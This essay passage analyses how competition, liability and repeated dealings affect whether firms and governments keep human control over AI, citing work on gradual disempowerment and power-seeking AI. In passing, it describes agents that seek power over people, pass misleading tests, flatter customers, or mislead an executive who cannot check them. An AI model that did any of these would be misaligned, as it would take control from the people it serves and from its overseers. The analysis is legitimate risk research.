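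A developer has even less reason to hold back a dangerous model if she expects someone else to release an equally dangerous one next month, because her sacrifice would then delay the danger by only a few weeks. If every developer thinks this way, they may all release models that each would have held back if the decision had been hers alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments could reason like this about fully automated AI research, and might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

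Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer, six-step argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He first put the probability at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later. The second step is that people have strong incentives to build and deploy highly capable AI agents. The third is that it is much harder to build agents that won't seek power over people than to build ones that will but are still "superficially attractive to deploy".

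Somebody could deploy such an agent because its good behaviour in tests misled her, or despite knowing the danger. Better tests would help in the first case but would do little for Grace's developer, who already has a realistic idea of the risk.

### Losses and liability

Competition also hurts firms that delegate badly. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Investors had to rescue the firm, and it merged with a competitor the next year. Where errors appear quickly and the company pays for them, competition gives it a reason to keep enough control to prevent them.

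But even after Knight's loss, trading firms rely on automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, rather than having a person approve every order. Competition can therefore preserve some kind of check without preserving human approval.

Rare losses deter companies less than frequent ones. Suppose a company gains $2 million a year by dropping human review, but runs a 5% risk each year of losing $60 million. The expected loss is $3 million a year, so dropping the review is a bad decision. Even so, the company has about a 60% chance of avoiding the loss for ten years. In those years it reports higher profits than a more careful competitor and can use them to cut prices. The competitor may dismiss its own reviewers or go out of business before the loss happens.

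Liability looks like a firmer obstacle because courts and customers want a person who answers for a decision, but that person doesn't have to be the one who makes it. Lawyers, for example, have signed briefs they hadn't checked. A company could meet a requirement for an answerable person by paying somebody to sign everything.

Liability should do more to protect human control when it makes the company pay for the harm. If courts made each firm in the two-firm example pay the full 5, both would keep control. If victims recovered only half of what they lost, each firm would pay 2.5 on average and both would delegate. Many victims never complain, as the low rate of appeals against health insurers suggests, and damage spread thinly over a million people may not lead to a single lawsuit. A firm that goes bankrupt can't pay in full. Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear the erosion of control, call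 for legal frameworks that put basic constraints on AI agents, so they evidently think the law can help.

### Leaders who could see it coming

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a different objection. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems are trustworthy, these people can ask whether their current course will cost them their power and get an honest answer. The critic doubts that they would still compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

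They could also learn to cooperate, since they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two firms in the example compete every year. A firm that starts delegating gains 4 in the first year, but once its rival delegates too, it earns 3 less in every later year than if both had kept control. By the end of the third year it is worse off by 2.

Such cooperation requires each firm to know what the others are doing. That is difficult when a company can officially require human sign-off but approve everything its AI proposes. Cooperation would also be much harder among two hundred hotels than between two AI companies. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to keep an expensive procedure, unless a government imposes it on all of them.

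The critic thinks a more likely danger is that a few people keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. An owner whose AI makes every decision still owns the company and can spend its profits as she likes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would lose their wages, but the critic replies that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. An executive who owns a lot of shares might therefore find it attractive to hand decisions to AI, even if this was bad for most of her employees.

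However, an owner or chief executive is less free than her title suggests. Investors can replace her if she puts human control ahead of growth. If she takes a week to discuss an acquisition with her advisers, a rival whose AI decides within minutes may buy the target first. She may also get worse advice than the critic assumes. To make the best case for the paper, the critic imagines customers who prefer AI that flatters them, and developers who stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still doubts that it is a large danger.

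Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping control costs a company something every year or only once. If a company that insists on human control grows 2% a year less than its rival, after 30 years it will be about 55% as large as the rival. If it can instead make sure that its AI serves the owners' interests by spending 5% of its value once, it will be 5% smaller and can let the AI compete as hard as anyone else's. Pessimists expect the cost to recur because each new system will need checking again, while optimists expect trustworthy AI systems to help check their successors. We can't settle this by looking at today's systems, because companies still discover after release that their agents do things nobody wanted.

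The optimists' solution also involves handing over trust. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes this from handing over decisions. A chief executive who asks an AI whether she is losing control can still decide for herself what to do. But if she can't check the answer, she is trusting the AI not to mislead her.

The critic also questions whether a handover would be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served their interests might make better decisions for them. If so, delegation would do no harm for a charge to prevent, and insisting on human control could be the worse mistake. This is a good reason to judge a handover by its results, but only if people can recognise bad results and still do something about them.

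### Taking control back

A handover could be temporary. People might reverse it after seeing the results. An AI with sound aims might also hand decisions back, for example after dealing with the emergency that led to the handover, or when it met problems it couldn't be trusted to handle.

AI systems in charge of rival companies might even slow the race down, if they were better than people at reaching agreements and proving that they would keep them. Proving this could be difficult. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that an AI might have to inspect all of a rival system's training data and code before trusting it, and the rival's owners would fear that the inspecting AI would pass on their secrets.

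Going back gets harder as people lose their skills, even if the AI does nothing to make it harder. Suppose the hotel company finds that its purchasing AI loses it $110,000 a year. In the first year, going back costs $50,000, because the former buyers still work there and know the suppliers, so the change pays for itself in under six months. After five years, the buyers have left, the suppliers deal only with the AI, and going back costs $500,000. The change would now take about four and a half years to pay for itself, and a manager who expects to change jobs in two years will probably leave the AI in place.

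Managers who only review an AI's proposals can lose their skills, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. The company might not notice, because the managers keep their titles, their meetings and the right to reject proposals.

Competition can stop firms from taking back control even if nobody has lost any skills. When both firms in the two-firm example delegate, each earns 7. A firm that stops delegating alone drops to 4, so each will wait for the other, although each would earn 10 if they stopped together. A company could at least stay able to work without AI by having its staff run a department without it for one week every quarter, but a competitor that skips the exercise saves the cost of that week.
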